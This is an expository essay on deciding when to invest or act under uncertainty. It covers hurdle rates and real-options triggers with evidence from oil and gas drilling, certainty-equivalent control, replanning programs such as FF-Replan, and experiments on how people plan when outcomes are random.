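Few managers calculate $b$. Many use a *hurdle rate*, a minimum rate of return that a project must be expected to earn, set above the return that investors actually require. Others use a *profitability index*, the ratio of a project's value to its cost, and invest only when it is well above 1. Textbooks treat both practices as errors or as ways of rationing scarce funds. McDonald asked whether they might approximate the formula by making firms wait.

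He tested a hurdle rate of 20 percent and a profitability index of 1.5 on a wide range of projects. Suppose, for example, that a project costs $1, has a volatility of 40 percent and earns income that is not expected to grow. If the interest rate is 8 percent and the required return is 12 percent, the exponent $b$ is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth $2. With a 20 percent hurdle rate, the firm invests when the yearly income reaches 20 cents, which makes the project worth 0.20/0.12, or about $1.67. If the project is worth $1 today, this plan is worth 24 cents, compared with 25 cents for the best plan.

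A single hurdle rate of 20 percent can suit quite different projects, because a higher required return lowers both the project value at which it is best to invest and the value at which the project meets the hurdle. With 30 percent volatility and no growth, the ideal hurdle rate is 16.7 percent for a required return of 8 percent, 19.6 percent for 12 percent, and 22.9 percent for 16 percent, all fairly close to 20 percent.

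The next table shows what share of the best value each rule achieved when volatility was 30 percent and the interest rate was 8 percent.

| Required return | Expected growth in income | 20% hurdle rate | Profitability index of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −3% | 95% | 97% |
| 8% | 0 | 98% | 87% |
| 8% | 3% | 99% | 71% |
| 12% | −3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 12% | 0 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 12% | 3% | 100% | 91% |
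| 16% | −3% | 92% | 95% |
| 16% | 0 | 91% | 99% |
| 16% | 3% | 89% | 99.5% |

The results look good partly because a 20 percent hurdle rate and a threshold of 1.5 suit these projects. If the required return is also 20 percent, the hurdle rate adds no margin, so the firm is back to the NPV rule, under which it invests at break-even and gains nothing. McDonald suggests using both rules and waiting until the project meets the stricter one. In his examples with volatility of 30 or 40 percent, this always secured at least 85 percent of the best possible value and usually more than 95 percent.

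When volatility is low, a fixed hurdle has the opposite weakness, because it makes the firm wait too long. With a required return of 8 percent, no growth and 20 percent volatility, the best trigger is 1.64 times the cost, but a firm using the 20 percent hurdle waits for 2.5 times. It still gets about 80 percent of the best value. If volatility is 10 percent, the best trigger is 1.28 times the cost, and a firm that waits for 2.5 gets only about a quarter of the best value. A fixed margin is a fair substitute for the formula only if it is roughly right for the volatility of the firm's usual projects.

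McDonald also considered projects that a firm can scrap to recover part of its outlay. If the firm could always recover half, the 20 percent hurdle would still secure at least 90 percent of the best value in the cases in the table. The option to scrap hardly changes the best trigger here, because a project worth several times its cost is unlikely to fall far enough for scrapping to make sense. If the firm could recover three-quarters of its outlay, it should invest sooner, and the profitability index of 1.5 secured as little as 55 percent of the best value.

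Competition matters more. Waiting too long loses less than investing too early only if the opportunity remains, and a rival may take it while the firm waits. One can allow for this risk by adding the yearly chance of losing the opportunity to both the interest rate and the payout rate. In Sick's example, a 20 percent chance each year lowers the best trigger from $319 to about $155. A firm that ignored its rivals and waited for $319 would secure only about half of the best value. McDonald reports that with this risk, the profitability index of 1.5 still did well in most cases, but secured as little as 20 percent of the best value when volatility was low and the required return high.

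A similar danger arises when prices tend to return to a usual level, as those of many natural resources do. The model's random walk lacks this tendency, so it exaggerates how far such prices will stray in the long run. McDonald warns that a firm that overlooks this may wait too long, and that the range of acceptable triggers is narrower than his figures suggest.

### What firms' hurdle rates reveal

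Firms demand large margins. In a 1987 survey by Lawrence Summers, which McDonald cites, 23 percent of companies discounted future income at more than 19 percent. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011) surveyed the finance chiefs of 127 American companies in 2003 for *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*. The average hurdle rate was 14.8 percent, only about half of which was the cost of capital, the return required by investors and lenders.

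For a project with a steady income, a hurdle rate of twice the cost of capital means waiting until the project is worth twice what it costs. Sick has heard the same figure as a rule of thumb for investing under uncertainty. In his example, it achieves 90 percent of the best possible value.

High hurdle rates don't show that finance chiefs have volatility in mind. Jagannathan and colleagues link the extra margin to the value of waiting. Proxies for that value explained 35 percent of the differences in hurdle rates between firms, while the standard measure of a company's market risk explained only 10 percent. But in their account, firms wait mostly for a better project, because they have too few managers to take on every profitable one, rather than because they are uncertain about the project in hand. Firms may also set high hurdles as a bargaining device. Fewer than 3 percent of the 4,600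 companies sent the survey replied.

### Does tolerance excuse careless analysis?

Sick regards the flatness of the curve as a problem for his own profession. A manager who analyses an investment soon finds that the volatility and the payout rate are hard to estimate, then learns that errors in either cost little, and goes back to a rule of thumb. Because acting somewhat early or late loses little, nobody feels any urgency about getting the timing right.

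He gives the example of oil companies that limit each year's investment to the cash left over from the year before. This makes them turn down some profitable projects, as they would if they accounted for the value of waiting. But they have the most to spend after a year of high prices, whatever the outlook for new wells, so they delay the wrong projects at the wrong times. Together, they make the industry's booms and busts worse.

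This complaint about the budget rule is fair, but the flatness of the curve doesn't support the rule. The curve shows that a firm can be careless about the size of the margin between a project's value and its cost. A firm that decides by last year's cash ignores that margin entirely, so it may invest at break-even in a good year and, in a bad year, turn down a project worth four times its cost.

Managers may also have personal reasons to choose a low trigger. Sick points out that companies often pay them according to sales, profits or the assets they run, and waiting adds to none of these, even when it is the wise choice. If the usual mistake is to invest too early, analyzing volatility more carefully will not fix it, because the managers are not trying to find the best trigger.

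Sick's best argument for careful analysis is that it makes a firm separate the risks it can respond to from those it cannot, and find out what flexibility it actually has. Alberta, for instance, leases oil land for seven years, and a company keeps the lease beyond that only if it finds and produces oil. Companies with such leases told Sick that they gain little by delaying, while those with permanent rights are much more patient. A firm that applied the $319 trigger to a seven-year lease would usually lose the lease before it drilled. A good estimate of volatility would not prevent this mistake, because it comes from misunderstanding the option.

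### Oil wells in Texas

*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2010) is the best-known test of whether firms respond to volatility as the theory recommends. Oil drilling suits the question because a firm can recover almost none of what it spends on a well, and because futures and options prices show what oil price traders expect and how much they expect it to vary. Kellogg studied 1,150 infill wells drilled in Texas between 1993 and 2003. Firms drill infill wells late in a field's life to reach pockets of oil that earlier wells missed. He kept only fields with a single operator, where no neighbour could drain the oil first.

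Oil prices crashed in 1998 and had risen above their pre-crash level by early 2000, but drilling recovered to only about two-thirds of its pre-crash level. Expected volatility had jumped during the crash and stayed high, which would give firms a reason to delay drilling.

To measure the response, Kellogg built a model of a firm that decides each month whether to drill. A single number, $\beta$, describes how the firm's view of volatility follows the market's. The market expected volatility of 12.3 percent at the start of the period, and the firm acts as if volatility were

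$$\sigma_{\text{firm}}=12.3\%\times\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{market}}}{12.3\%}\right)^{\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the firm always acts as if volatility were 12.3 percent, and if $\beta$ is 1, it shares the market's view of volatility and responds optimally. Kellogg found that a $\beta$ of 1.039, close to 1, best explained when firms drilled.

He also worked out what a firm could lose by not responding to changes in expected volatility. In his example, a well should produce 17,000 barrels, at an expected price of $30 a barrel and a drilling cost of $412,585. Drilling at once earns an expected profit of $97,414. If the market expects volatility of 34 percent, the firm should wait, and the prospect is worth $148,000. A firm that still expected 12.3 percent would drill at once and lose about a third of that value.

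The loss is large because the well is worth only 24 percent more than it costs and the firm's estimate of volatility is barely a third of the true figure. In Sick's example, a firm that makes a similar mistake, assuming 10 percent volatility when the true figure is 30 percent, also loses about a third. The loss would be smaller with a much better well or a smaller misjudgement.

The published version, Kellogg (2014), keeps the conclusion that firms responded about as much as they should and describes the cost of not responding as "economically significant". Its online appendix puts the average drilling cost at $386,501, about 6 percent less than before, so the dollar figures in the example are approximate. The working paper gave a standard error of 0.064 for the estimate of 1.039, but the appendix includes a correction that roughly triples the standard errors for estimates near 1. Even so,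 a value of zero is very unlikely under the main model.

A bigger reason for doubt is that volatility rose and drilling fell at about the same time in 1998, and both changes lasted. Anything else that discouraged drilling from then on could therefore look like a response to volatility. When Kellogg allowed for a permanent change in July 1998, the best estimate was 1.060, but 0.416 fitted the data almost as well. He found little support for other explanations. Texas employed more petroleum engineers and geologists in 2001 than in 1998, so a staff shortage is an unlikely cause. The output of new wells showed no sign that the remaining sites had suddenly become worse, though those data were too noisy to rule it out.

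The estimate falls to 0.288, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, if one measures expected volatility by the past year's price changes instead of the expectations built into option prices. Kellogg attributes this to past prices being a poor guide to what firms believed.

If the true figure were 0.416, firms would have acted as if volatility were about 19 percent when the market expected 34 percent. With Sick's interest and payout rates, a firm that made this mistake would still get about 89 percent of the best value. So the data leave some doubt about whether Texan firms responded fully, but this matters less for their profits than for the theory.

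Most of these firms were small, and many drilled only one well in the period. Kellogg thinks it unlikely that they solved the equations in his model. They may have used rules of thumb that worked about as well, which is easier to believe because the curve is flat.

### Gas wells in Oklahoma

*Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2019) examines how close firms came to the best trigger. It covers 2,853 sites in Oklahoma where a firm already had one shale gas well and could drill more at any time, as long as the first well kept producing. Firms had drilled again at 680 of these sites. For each of the 680, the researchers estimated what the new well was worth when the firm drilled it, and used the formula for $V^{*}$ to calculate how much it should have been worth before the firm went ahead.

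Firms clearly were not following the NPV rule. The average well cost about $4.74 million and was worth $6.66 million, so they were investing at a margin of about 40 percent. The formula's average trigger was $7.08 million, a margin of about 49 percent.

The $0.42 million difference that Décaire and colleagues describe as value forgone overstates the loss, because a firm that waits for the trigger does not get the larger profit today and may never get it if gas prices fall. With the average figures, the formula for the value of waiting gives about $1.94 million, while drilling at once brought $1.92 million, so by this reckoning the early start cost about 1 percent of the option's value. The true average loss must be higher, because some firms were much further from the trigger than others and the loss grows faster than the distance. A well that fell short of the average trigger by $0.87 million,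 the median gap in the study, would lose about 7 percent of the option's value.

The same point applies more strongly to an earlier draft, Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2017), which covered a single gas field and reported that firms gave up 52 percent of the option value by drilling too early. It reported a profit of $1.25 million at the time of drilling and $2.60 million at the trigger, for wells that cost about $4.8 million. Under the formula, waiting is worth about $1.47 million for such a well, so drilling at once would lose roughly 15 percent of that.

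Part of even this smaller loss may not be real, because firms can know things about a site that researchers' estimates leave out. In the 2019 study, Décaire and colleagues first estimated a well's value using only the output of the first well on the same site. But wells next to sites where other companies had already drilled produced more than those estimates predicted. When they accounted for this, the estimated share of such wells that firms had drilled too early fell from 57 to 44 percent. Some firms that seemed to drill too early had probably learned from their neighbours that their gas was worth more.

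The published version, Décaire, Gilje and colleagues (2020), concludes that neighbours' drilling matters as much as volatility in explaining when firms drill. This complicates the choice of a margin, since McDonald and Siegel's model assumes that the firm always knows $V$ and that $V$ changes only at random. If other firms' wells will soon reveal how much gas there is, a firm has another reason to wait. Décaire and Wittry (2022), in *Learning and Investment*, examined this motive with data on 8,725 drilling options in Oklahoma and Louisiana from 2005 to 2020. In theory, each firm would like the others to drill first, so all of them may hold back even if prices are steady. An observer who considered only price volatility would think they were demanding too large a margin.

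Evidence from outside the oil and gas industry is thinner. *When Are Real Options Exercised?* (Moel 2002) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 and found that option theory usefully described when companies opened and shut them. Decisions to shut a mine also depended on features of the company's management that the theory leaves out.

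## Why does planning as if the future were certain often work when plans can be revised?

A firm that drills a well too early can't undo the decision, but someone heating a room can adjust the heating every hour. When a decision can be revised like this, ignoring uncertainty may do little or no harm.

Suppose a room is 4 degrees too cold. Warming it by $u$ degrees costs $u^2$ in fuel, and discomfort counts as the square of the remaining gap. The best plan is to warm it by 2 degrees, which gives 4 for fuel and 4 for discomfort, a total of 8. Warming it by 1 or 3 degrees gives a total of 10. Now suppose the weather makes the room 1 degree warmer or colder than planned, with equal probability. Under the 2-degree plan, the gap is then 1 or 3, so discomfort averages 5 and the total averages 9. Warming the room by 1 or 3 degrees gives an average total of 11. The weather adds 1 to the average total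 of every plan, so 2 degrees is still best.

In general, if the planned gap is $g$ and the weather changes it by $w$, which averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(g+w)^2]=g^2+2g\,\mathbb{E}[w]+\mathbb{E}[w^2]=g^2+\sigma^2.$$

The middle term disappears because $w$ averages zero, and $\sigma^2$ is the same whatever one does, so the best action is the same whether or not one takes the uncertainty into account. This property is called *certainty equivalence*. The EVIU is therefore zero, even if the noise is large and makes outcomes much worse.

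When preferences are quadratic and constraints are linear, the best strategy's first action is the one a planner would choose after setting every uncertain quantity to its mean. Herbert Simon proved a version of this result in 1956 for decisions over many periods, and Theil generalized it in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). Theil later explained these conditions in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*.

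The theorem covers only the first action. In the next period the planner has to look at what has happened and solve the problem again. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online lecture, has an example in which a gap shrinks by 10 percent each period on its own and the planner can shrink it further at a cost. The best correction is about 52 percent of the current gap, and a numerical check in the lecture confirms that this percentage stays the same as the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3. For a planner who starts 4 units from the target, the lecture's formulas give an expected total cost of about 24 without noise, 52 with a standard deviation of 1, and 275 with a standard deviation of 3.

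A planner who worked out all the corrections at the start and never revised them would do much worse. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it would eventually add about 5.3 per period to this planner's loss, compared with about 1.5 for one who replans. In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove that in the classical version of this problem, the total reduction in loss from revising grows in proportion to the number of periods. A planner who ignores uncertainty but keeps revising gets the full reduction.

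Certainty equivalence still requires good forecasts. If the weather usually cools the room by a degree, a planner who assumes no change will heat it too little. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent divide the method into two steps. The first is to plan as if the future were known, and the second is to substitute the best forecasts for the unknown values. They show that a decision maker who distrusts the forecasting model can keep the first step and change only the second.

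### Small errors near the best action

Few real loss functions are exactly quadratic. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) works out the loss from ignoring noise in other cases. *Nominal model predictive control* is a widely used form of certainty equivalent control in which the controller makes a new plan after every step. When the noise is small, the error in the controller's action is of order $\sigma^2$ and the resulting loss is of order $\sigma^4$. Doubling the noise therefore multiplies the error by about four and the loss by about sixteen.

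This happens in the room example if large gaps are more unpleasant than before. Suppose the discomfort is the fourth power of the gap, divided by eight. Without noise, the best plan is still to warm the room by 2 degrees. The table shows what happens if the weather then moves the temperature up or down by a fixed amount, with equal probability.

| Size of the temperature change | Best extra warming, beyond 2 degrees | Loss from ignoring the noise | Loss as a share of the best cost |
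|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.034 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 6% |

For small $\sigma$, the expected cost of an action $u$ is approximately

$$Q(u)+\tfrac12\sigma^2c(u),$$

where $Q(u)$ is its cost without noise and $c(u)$ measures how sharply the cost curves around the planned result. There is no term in $\sigma$ itself, because small pushes in opposite directions cancel on average. With a quadratic cost, $c(u)$ is the same for every action and the best action does not move. Otherwise, the best action moves to where a further change would raise one term as fast as it lowers the other, which is a distance of about

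$$\delta=\frac{\sigma^2\,|c'(u)|}{2\,Q''(u)}$$

from the action that looks best without noise. At that action the cost curve is flat, so being off by $\delta$ costs only about $\tfrac12Q''(u)\,\delta^2$. Since $\delta$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$, the loss is proportional to $\sigma^4$. The same flatness made the exact investment trigger unimportant in Sick's example.

Messerer and colleagues extend this to many periods by working backwards from the last. They show that at each step noise has no first-order effect on the best achievable future cost, so the one-step argument still applies. The average costs of a controller that ignores noise and one that allows for it therefore differ only in terms of fourth order and above. W. H. Fleming obtained a similar result in 1971 for decisions made continuously.

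The proof requires smooth costs and dynamics, with no hard limits on actions or outcomes. Each step must have a single best action, with costs that curve upwards around it. The noise must average zero, stay within bounds and be independent from one step to the next. The controller must also observe the current state exactly. Even then, the result shows only how fast the loss shrinks as the noise shrinks, so the loss can still be large for a particular amount of noise.

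Messerer and colleagues tested the result on an unstable system with ten steps. The controller's task is to keep a quantity near zero, with a steep penalty if it falls below −0.1. Noise adds or subtracts $\sigma$ at each step with equal probability, which gives 1,024 possible sequences, few enough to calculate both controllers' average costs without sampling. At $\sigma=0.05$ the costs were barely distinguishable. When the quantity started far from zero, the fourth-power pattern broke down at about $\sigma=0.1$, because the noise could now carry the quantity into the region around the −0.1 threshold and the controller that ignored noise was not designed to leave a margin.

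Sharp changes in the penalty for error can break the pattern even when the noise is tiny. Suppose each degree too cold carries a penalty of 10, each degree too warm carries a penalty of 1, heating is free and the noise follows a bell curve. The best plan is to aim about $1.3\sigma$ too warm, which gives an average penalty of $1.8\sigma$, compared with $4.4\sigma$ for aiming at exactly the right temperature. Halving the noise only halves the extra penalty from ignoring it, whereas in the smooth case it would cut that extra penalty to about a sixteenth. The airport traveller faced the same problem, since missing a plane by a minute meant losing nearly seven hours.

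Messerer and colleagues conclude that controllers that allow for uncertainty can do significantly better than controllers that ignore it only when the disturbances are large or there are constraints. Constraints matter in practice because many industrial processes run close to a limit on temperature or pressure.

### Why buying a ticket is different

These conditions don't hold for a choice between a committed and a flexible option, such as a nonrefundable and a refundable ticket, because there are no options in between. The chooser picks either the right option or the wrong one, so there is no range of small errors that cause almost no loss.

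Suppose a flexible option leads to two outcomes that are equally good on average, and $s$ is again the standard deviation of the difference between them. Flexibility is then worth about $0.4s$. If the committed option is ahead by 1 before counting this value, ignoring volatility causes no loss until $s$ exceeds about 2.5. Above that, the loss rises steadily with $s$. If the committed option has no lead, halving the volatility halves the loss.

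Replanning cannot correct the mistake either. A traveller with a non-refundable ticket can make a new plan every day and still not get the money back.

Many practical problems fall between heating a room and buying a ticket. In these problems, the actions are separate choices, but later choices can undo most of the damage from a poor one.

### The program that ignored chance and won

Computer scientists tested this kind of problem in 2004, at the first international competition for programs that plan under uncertainty. Each program received a goal, took an action, learned the result and chose again. It had 15 minutes to make up to 30 attempts at each problem. Most entries were based on methods that take probabilities into account, but the winner, FF-Replan, ignored them.

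*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that first replaced each action's possible results with the single most likely one. It gave the simplified problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, and followed FF's plan until something unexpected happened. Then it ran FF again to get a new plan from the current situation.

Fourteen of the twenty problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. An action could fail, for example by dropping a block on the table or taking a lorry to the wrong city, but the program could always recover. FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 attempts at each of twelve of these problems. On the other two, FF was too slow.

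The method could fail if it kept the wrong result. In a travel problem, every journey needed a final step that usually failed and had to be repeated. The simplified problem kept only the most likely result, which was failure, so it had no solution and FF-Replan never reached the goal. A later version treated every possible result as something the program could choose, so FF could plan on the final step succeeding, and it reached the goal in all 30 attempts. This version did not enter the 2006 competition, but in later tests it had the highest success rate in five of the nine types of problem and the second-highest in the other four.

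These results show that ignoring chance can beat other ways of planning in a limited time. They do not show that it comes close to the best possible plan. In the 2006 block-stacking problems, a rival called FOALP succeeded every time with an average of 37 actions, while the new version of FF-Replan succeeded 86 percent of the time and needed 73. Yoon and colleagues say that FF-Replan did so well because most of the competition's problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. (People simplify in a similar way: the volunteers in the treasure-chest game of Lei and colleagues also tended to plan as if nothing were left to chance.)

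In these competitions, the randomness came mostly from actions that could go wrong, while the goal stayed the same. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about volatile environments, but the importance of being able to recover carries over.

### Dead ends

Two driving problems from 2004 show this. In both, the car can get a flat tyre, and only some places have a spare. In the first, the driver can pay for roadside help, and FF-Replan reached the destination in all 30 attempts. In the second, there is no roadside help, so a flat tyre without a spare ends the journey. One route has spare tyres along it and the other has none. FF-Replan reached the destination in only 7 of 30 attempts, while another program succeeded every time.

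Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, tried to identify the problems in which ignoring chance does harm. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) gives their conditions in plain language. There must be more than one way to reach the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which one it follows. There must also be a *dead end*, a situation from which the goal can't be reached. Finally, some choice must make that dead end less likely without giving up on the goal, because knowing the risk doesn't help if every path carries the same risk.

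Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. People nearby will certainly put it back if the person calls for help. The person can also climb down without the ladder, which takes fewer steps but carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. A program that keeps only the most likely result of each action assumes that the climb will succeed, so it picks the climb. A program that can choose among all possible results makes the same mistake. Replanning can't help here because the only surprise that could prompt it is the fatal fall.

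Suppose instead that there is a thick mattress under the roof, so a climber who falls only has to go back up to the roof and try again. Each attempt takes two minutes, and waiting for the ladder takes ten. The climber needs 1.67 attempts on average, or a little over three minutes, so climbing is the better choice. The program that ignores falls still underestimates how long the climb will take, but it now chooses correctly.

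A better simplification penalizes unlikely results, so that the program looks for the single most probable path to the goal. This solves the original roof problem, because calling for help is certain to succeed and climbing succeeds with probability 0.6. But suppose that one of two neighbours will bring the ladder, each with probability 0.5. Help is still certain to arrive, but the program compares 0.5 with 0.6 and chooses to climb, because it considers each neighbour separately when it should add the two probabilities.

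A dead end is an extreme commitment because no later choice can make any difference. After most commitments, later choices can still recover something, and the loss depends on how expensive that recovery is. In the British power study, planners who built the wrong lines in 2010 could add others in 2020, and most of them lost little.

### Planning against many possible futures

Planning for many futures instead of one can avoid the fatal climb. The computer draws a random future, which fixes how every action would turn out, and finds the best plan as if that future were known. It repeats this many times, averages the results for each possible first action, and takes the action with the best average. After seeing what happens, it plans again. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, reported that such a planner did better than FF-Replan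 and several other programs on many problems.

On the roof, the climb succeeds in about 60 percent of the sampled futures, and calling for help succeeds in all of them, whichever neighbour comes, so the planner calls for help. Unlike a planner that uses a single figure, this one can also assign some value to flexibility, because it makes different later choices in different futures.

The method is slow because it has to solve many planning problems before each action. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues looked for ways to reduce this work in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*. Each plan also uses knowledge of the future that the real planner will not have, and more computing power would not fix that.

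This kind of planning can go wrong for the earlier landowner, who faced a later gain of $30 million or loss of $20 million. If waiting a year will reveal nothing, developing now is worth $10 million and waiting is worth $5 million. But the planner treats each sampled future as certain, so in half of them it waits and then collects $30 million, and in the other half it waits and then leaves the land alone. Waiting therefore appears to be worth $15 million, so the landowner waits and earns $5 million less on average than by developing now.

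Ignoring uncertainty makes a flexible option look less valuable than it is, and planning in hindsight can make it look more valuable than it is. Planning in hindsight treats all uncertainty as volatility that will be resolved before the next choice, even when the information will never arrive. If the landowner will learn the outcome during the year, the $15 million figure is correct.

A method called *policy rollout* avoids this error by simulating what the planner would do with the information it would have. The computer tries each possible first action in many random futures. A simple replanner such as FF-Replan makes all the later choices, without information about what will happen next. The computer then picks the first action with the best average result. If the landowner learns nothing by waiting, the replanner chooses to develop anyway, and the method correctly values waiting at $5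 million. If the landowner learns the outcome, the replanner chooses accordingly, and waiting is worth $15 million. Yoon, Fern and Givan tried a prototype on a block-stacking problem in which blocks can explode, and it did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

This may be all the analysis a planner needs to choose between a committed and a flexible option. The planner accounts for chance when choosing the option and can ignore it afterwards. The estimate undervalues the flexible option if a better strategy would make more use of its flexibility later, but it does not credit that option with information that nobody will have.

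### Paying to find out

Most of these examples assume that the planner sees the current situation exactly. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead consider a planner who has only an estimate of it and treats that estimate as exact, while allowing correctly for future noise. If costs and dynamics change smoothly, they can put an upper limit on the loss. In the standard case, this limit is proportional to the largest average error in the estimate.

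They also point out that a planner who treats the estimate as exact will never pay to learn the true situation, because there seems to be nothing to learn. The party host who put the tables on the porch would never spend $1 on a forecast, even though the forecast was the reason for choosing the porch. Planning in hindsight has the same problem, because the planner already knows the weather in each sampled future.

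Maynard-Zhang and colleagues show that such a loss can keep growing, even in a problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their model, the controller can observe more when it acts more strongly. A controller that ignores uncertainty acts strongly only when it estimates that the system is far from its target. When the estimated distance is close to zero, it does almost nothing and learns almost nothing, so its estimate stays close to zero whatever the system's actual state.

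The loss depends on how much the controller's ordinary actions reveal. If they reveal very little, no strategy can improve on a plan fixed at the start by more than a limited total amount, however long the process runs. If they reveal a lot, the controller that ignores uncertainty keeps increasing its advantage over the fixed plan, as it does in the classical problem. In a range between these cases, that controller's total advantage is limited, while the best strategy's advantage grows every period. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues prove this by constructing a controller that occasionally takes a larger action than its estimate justifies, in order to learn from the result.

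## Do people allow for volatility when they plan?

FF-Replan ignored chance because working out every possibility takes too long. People also have limited time and attention, so they may simplify in the same way. Lei and colleagues tested this with their treasure-chest game in three online experiments, each with 100 American adults. One experiment used unreliable labels, one used volatility, and one used imperfect control.

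The 35 chests form a triangle, and a player makes seven choices on the way down. Each volunteer played 150 games across five levels of randomness and always knew the current level. In one experiment, each chest had a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent chance of being a mystery chest. In the volatility experiment, the game redrew each lower chest at each step with one of the same five probabilities. With imperfect control, the chance that the game would reverse a move ranged from 0 to 50 percent, and at 50 percent the player has no control.

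As randomness rose, the volunteers spent less time thinking before their first choice, when people do most of their planning in this game. Their choices also depended less on differences in value. The table shows the changes from the lowest level of randomness to the highest, calculated from the paper's fitted trends.

| Kind of randomness | Fall in thinking time before the first choice | Fall in sensitivity to value | Fall in points per choice |
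|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable labels | 47% | 84% | 1.16 |
| Volatility | 39% | 83% | 1.26 |
| Imperfect control | 37% | 86% | 1.27 |

It makes sense to think for less time when the labels are less reliable, because thinking then achieves less. If anything, the volunteers thought too long when the labels were least reliable. Every label was then meaningless, yet they still took about half as long as when every label was accurate. Lei and colleagues preregistered their design and hypotheses, but they describe the analysis of thinking time as exploratory.

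### Modelling the choices

To find out how the volunteers decided, Lei and colleagues compared many models of a player's choices. In each model, the player first ignores part of the tree, considering only the next few rows, only chests with labels above some number, or only the few highest labels. The player then values the left and right sides by one of five rules. One rule calculates the true expected value, allowing for randomness. The other four treat the labels as certain and use the total along the best path, the sum of the average labels in each row, the total of all the labels, or the single highest label.

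The model then turns the two values, $V_L$ and $V_R$, into a probability of going left:

$$P(\text{left})=\frac{\lambda}{2}+\frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(V_L-V_R)}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of choices the player makes at random, without paying attention, and $\beta$ is the player's sensitivity to value. Suppose the player always pays attention and one side is worth two points more. With $\beta=1$, the player chooses the better side 88 percent of the time. If sensitivity falls by 84 percent, as it did with unreliable labels, this drops to 58 percent.

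A player can save effort either by considering less of the tree or by comparing the two sides less carefully, which lowers $\beta$. In the models that predicted choices best in all three experiments, the player looks a fixed number of rows ahead and treats the labels as certain, and $\beta$ falls as randomness rises. The best-path and row-average rules did best overall. In the volatility experiment, the rules that used the total of the labels or the highest label were also competitive.

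Lei and colleagues explain this by the mental effort of comparing two sides precisely, which is less likely to be worthwhile when chance may wipe out the difference. In their simulation of a player who weighs points against effort, the player's best sensitivity also fell as randomness rose. Valuing the two sides in a simple way may also save effort, even when the full calculation is possible.

It is less clear which kind of effort people save. *Uncertainty affects planning effort, but not plans* (Lei and Ma, 2024) reported an earlier version of the work, with unreliable labels and imperfect control, and concluded that people looked fewer steps ahead as randomness rose. The 2026 paper compared that explanation with falling sensitivity, which predicted choices better. Both versions found that people spent less time thinking.

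### Did the volunteers ignore uncertainty?

The finding that people treat the labels as certain depends on how the models differ in each experiment. For example, suppose a player has two choices left. Going left leads to a choice between chests labelled 7 and 1, and going right leads to a choice between two chests labelled 6. A player following the best-path rule always goes left, because 7 is the highest label. One following the row-average rule always goes right, because the labels there average 6, compared with 4 on the left.

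With unreliable labels, the 7 is the better target at every level below 100 percent. The same holds for whole paths. If the labels on a path of seven chests add up to $T$ and each chest has probability $q$ of being a mystery chest, the path is worth

$$(1-q)\,T+35q$$

on average. Raising $q$ shrinks the differences between paths but does not change their order. Lei and Ma point out that the full calculation and the best-path rule therefore favour the same path. A player who ignores this kind of uncertainty loses nothing by it.

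It also makes the two rules very hard to tell apart. The full calculation gives smaller differences in value, but a larger $\beta$ can compensate for this. When $\beta$ can vary by level, as in the best-fitting models, the two rules predict exactly the same choices at every level except 100 percent. At that level, the player should be indifferent under the full calculation, but the volunteers still leaned towards higher labels. They were responding to meaningless numbers, but this did not lower their expected score, because every path was worth the same on average.

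The fall in sensitivity could have another explanation for the same reason. If a player calculated the true averages and cared equally about every real point, a model that uses the labels would still estimate lower sensitivity as the labels became less reliable. When three-quarters of the chests are mystery chests, a one-point difference in labels is worth only a quarter of a point on average. The paper's fitted trend puts sensitivity at that level at about a quarter of its starting value, which is what we would expect from such a player. So the shorter thinking times are better evidence of reduced effort than the fall in $\beta$.

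Imperfect control gives a stronger test because the best path can change. If the game reverses the last move with probability $q$, a player who aims for the 7 sometimes gets the 1. Going left is worth $7-6q$ on average and going right is worth 6, so the player should go right when $q$ is above one in six. Neither the best-path rule nor the row-average rule changes its choice at that point, yet both predicted the volunteers' choices better than the full calculation did. This is the best evidence in the study that people leave chance out of their plans. Some of the full calculation's poor performance must come from the 50 percent level, where it again predicts indifference.

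Volatility is different because the player can respond to new labels. Suppose the game may redraw the chests once, and the player sees the new labels before the last choice. The side with a 7 and a 1 is better if each chest has less than a 50 percent chance of being redrawn. Above that, the side with two 6s is better, because a 6 is a more useful fallback than a 1 if the other chest on its side gets worse. At 75 percent, the two 6s are ahead by an eighth of a point.

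The volatility experiment could not show whether people allow for volatility when they plan. Lei and colleagues left out the full calculation because the tree can have up to $9^{35}$ possible states, too many for a computer or a volunteer to work through. They might have been able to estimate the values by simulating a sample of futures, as some planning programs do. Without such an estimate, the experiment shows only which of several simple rules best fits people's choices. Two of the best-fitting rules, best-path and row-average, lead to opposite choices in the example, so the results do not show whether people preferred a single excellent path or a side with several good ones.

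The tree also lacks a committed option. Every chest above the last row has two chests below it, so going left or right always leaves the same number of later choices. The three-chest game with labels 7, 6 and 6 would give a more direct test, because people who allow for volatility should switch to the flexible side once the chance of redrawing exceeds about a third.

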